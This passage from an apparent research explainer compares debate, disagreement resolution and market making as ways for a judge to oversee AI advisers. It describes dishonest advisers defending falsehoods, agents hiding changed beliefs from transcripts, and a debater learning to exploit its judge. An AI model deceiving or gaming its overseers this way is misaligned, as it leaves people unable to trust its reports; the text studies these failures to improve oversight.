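Disagreement resolution beat debate by 13 points on average, but debate was a weak baseline. Exactly one adviser was right about each question, so a judge choosing between them at random would have scored 50 per cent. With one pair of advisers, disagreement resolution scored 13 points higher than reading two separate arguments, but with the other pair it scored 3 points lower.

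Another test gives better evidence that the conversation helped. The researchers selected questions so that each adviser was right about half the time, so always following the same adviser would give about 50 per cent accuracy. Across the 12 combinations of advisers, judges and question sets, accuracy averaged 59 per cent with disagreement resolution and 42 per cent with debate. The advisers in disagreement resolution must therefore have moved towards the truth more often than away from it.

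The comparison changed several things at once. The debaters had to defend their first answers to the end, whereas Irving and colleagues' game lets both debaters give the same answer. Letting either side concede would show more clearly whether competition itself causes the harm. The judges were also very weak. With stronger judges, debate did better by about three or four points. No people took part, and in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate helped people but not the weaker models.

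The judge did almost nothing to resolve disagreements. The advisers agreed on all but 12 questions, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Accuracy was therefore almost exactly the share of questions on which the advisers agreed on the right answer. On the hardest set, Claude alone was right 64 per cent of the time, but after it talked to GPT-4o, the judges were right only 38 per cent of the time. In about six cases out of ten, the advisers agreed on a wrong answer and the judge accepted it.

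### How advisers come to agree on something false

Because one adviser was always right, the experiment left out questions on which both start with the same wrong answer. Disagreement resolution does not apply to these questions, because the advisers already agree. Such questions may be common. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

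Discussion can also lead advisers away from the right answer. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tested groups of agents on everyday moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the evidence. After discussion, the groups got 19.2 per cent of these cases wrong, partly because relevant facts were no longer being mentioned. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found premature consensus in 1,913 records of agents working together. In 1,053 of them, agents agreed because others did, or treated agreement as evidence.

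Even when models come to agree, some may not have changed their minds. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models for facts such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the models changed between 8 and 90 per cent of their answers to match, depending on the model. Ni and Zou examined the models' internal activity as they gave in and found clear traces of the original country, Spain, in three of the four models, though nobody had mentioned it. When they hid the model's own earlier answer, they found such traces in all four. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has changed its mind, although the traces don't prove that the models still believed their first answer.

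### If one adviser is dishonest

Jiang and colleagues assume that advisers generally follow instructions and reason honestly. They say that a dishonest adviser would harm debate and disagreement resolution similarly, but disagreement resolution has an extra weakness. Suppose a dishonest adviser defends a wrong answer and never gives in. The two can then never agree on the right answer. The best remaining outcome is a split, which leaves the decision to the judge. If the judge picks the right side of a split with probability q, and the honest adviser gives in with probability y, the judge's accuracy is

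debate: q; disagreement resolution: (1 − y)q.

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, give some idea of how large y might be. They had one agent repeatedly assert a false answer to a factual question over 16 rounds of discussion, then privately asked the others what they thought. A single honest agent talking to the liar ended up with the false answer 45.6 per cent of the time. With that value of y and a judge who guesses, accuracy would be 50 per cent after a debate and 27 per cent after disagreement resolution. This is a rough guide, since nobody had told the honest agents to check claims or look for a crux.

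Adding honest agents barely helped. In groups of ten with one liar, 39.3 per cent of the honest agents ended up with the false answer to the same questions, and the difference from groups with fewer honest agents could be due to chance. With three liars in the group, honest agents privately gave the false answer after 51.6 per cent of their turns but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7 per cent. These agents changed their minds without saying so, while Ni and Zou's models may have kept something of their old view after agreeing in public. A judge could not read the agents' opinions from the transcript in either case.

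### Whether to keep an adversary

A debater's duty to object protects the judge when the other side is lying, and it also helps when everyone is honest but too quick to agree. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) models a group whose initial majority is wrong. Discussion can overturn that majority only if agents withhold dissent at a rate below

c* = γ/(γ + a),

where γ is the net rate at which agents correct themselves after seeing dissent, and a is the rate at which they come to believe what they have said. If γ is 0.1 and a is 0.3, for example, agents must voice their dissent more than three-quarters of the time. Telling real models not to withhold dissent made discussion more useful, as the theory predicts.

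Chang and Chang (2026) argue in *TRACE* that advisers built from the same model tend to produce the same familiar answers, so their agreement may reflect the model more than the world. They add that assigning one adviser an opposing role can bring out arguments it would not otherwise have made. The paper doesn't test this.

An adversary may learn to object to nearly everything and to exploit the judge, as Bob did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. An adviser that is free to concede can inform the judge by conceding, but only if it is honest. The protocol of Li and colleagues does not assume that Alice is honest, because it limits her chance of defending a falsehood whatever she does.

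One could also combine the designs by letting two advisers work towards an agreed answer and then rewarding a separate adversary for changing the judge's mind about it. As in market making, the adversary would have no side of its own. This would expose some wrong answers that the advisers agreed on, but the adversary might also talk the judge out of correct ones, and it would be of little use if it missed the same errors as the advisers.

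### What the judge has at the end

| Design | What the judge gets | What the judge learns about the AI systems' beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| debate | a winner to choose | little, since each side would argue its case regardless |
| market making | a forecast of the judge's own final belief | nothing directly, since the predictor reports the judge's view |
| disagreement resolution | usually a single answer | what both advisers say they believe |

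In market making, the judge and the predictor can end up with common knowledge of what the judge believes. They won't necessarily have common knowledge that this belief is true, or of what the predictor thinks.

If all three parties have common knowledge that the advisers are honest, disagreement resolution can also give them common knowledge of what the advisers believe. When both advisers say they believe an answer, the judge is in the same position as the stranger at the end of Ann and Ben's conversation. Without common knowledge of their honesty, the advisers may have a common belief in the answer, which the judge knows about only from their report. Even if the advisers are known to be honest, the answer may be wrong. A judge who knew only that agreed answers in the experiment were right about 62 per cent of the time should be about 62 per cent confident in one. The three would then have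 common p-belief in the answer for p no higher than about 0.62, however confident the advisers were.

A judge who hears only that both advisers chose 3/7 has to trust them, so it is better for the judge to check the crux. In the number puzzle, even a weak judge can confirm that (3 + 3/7) × 7 is 24 and that GPT-4o's sum leaves out a 7. If the judge does this in front of both advisers, all three can have common knowledge of the answer.
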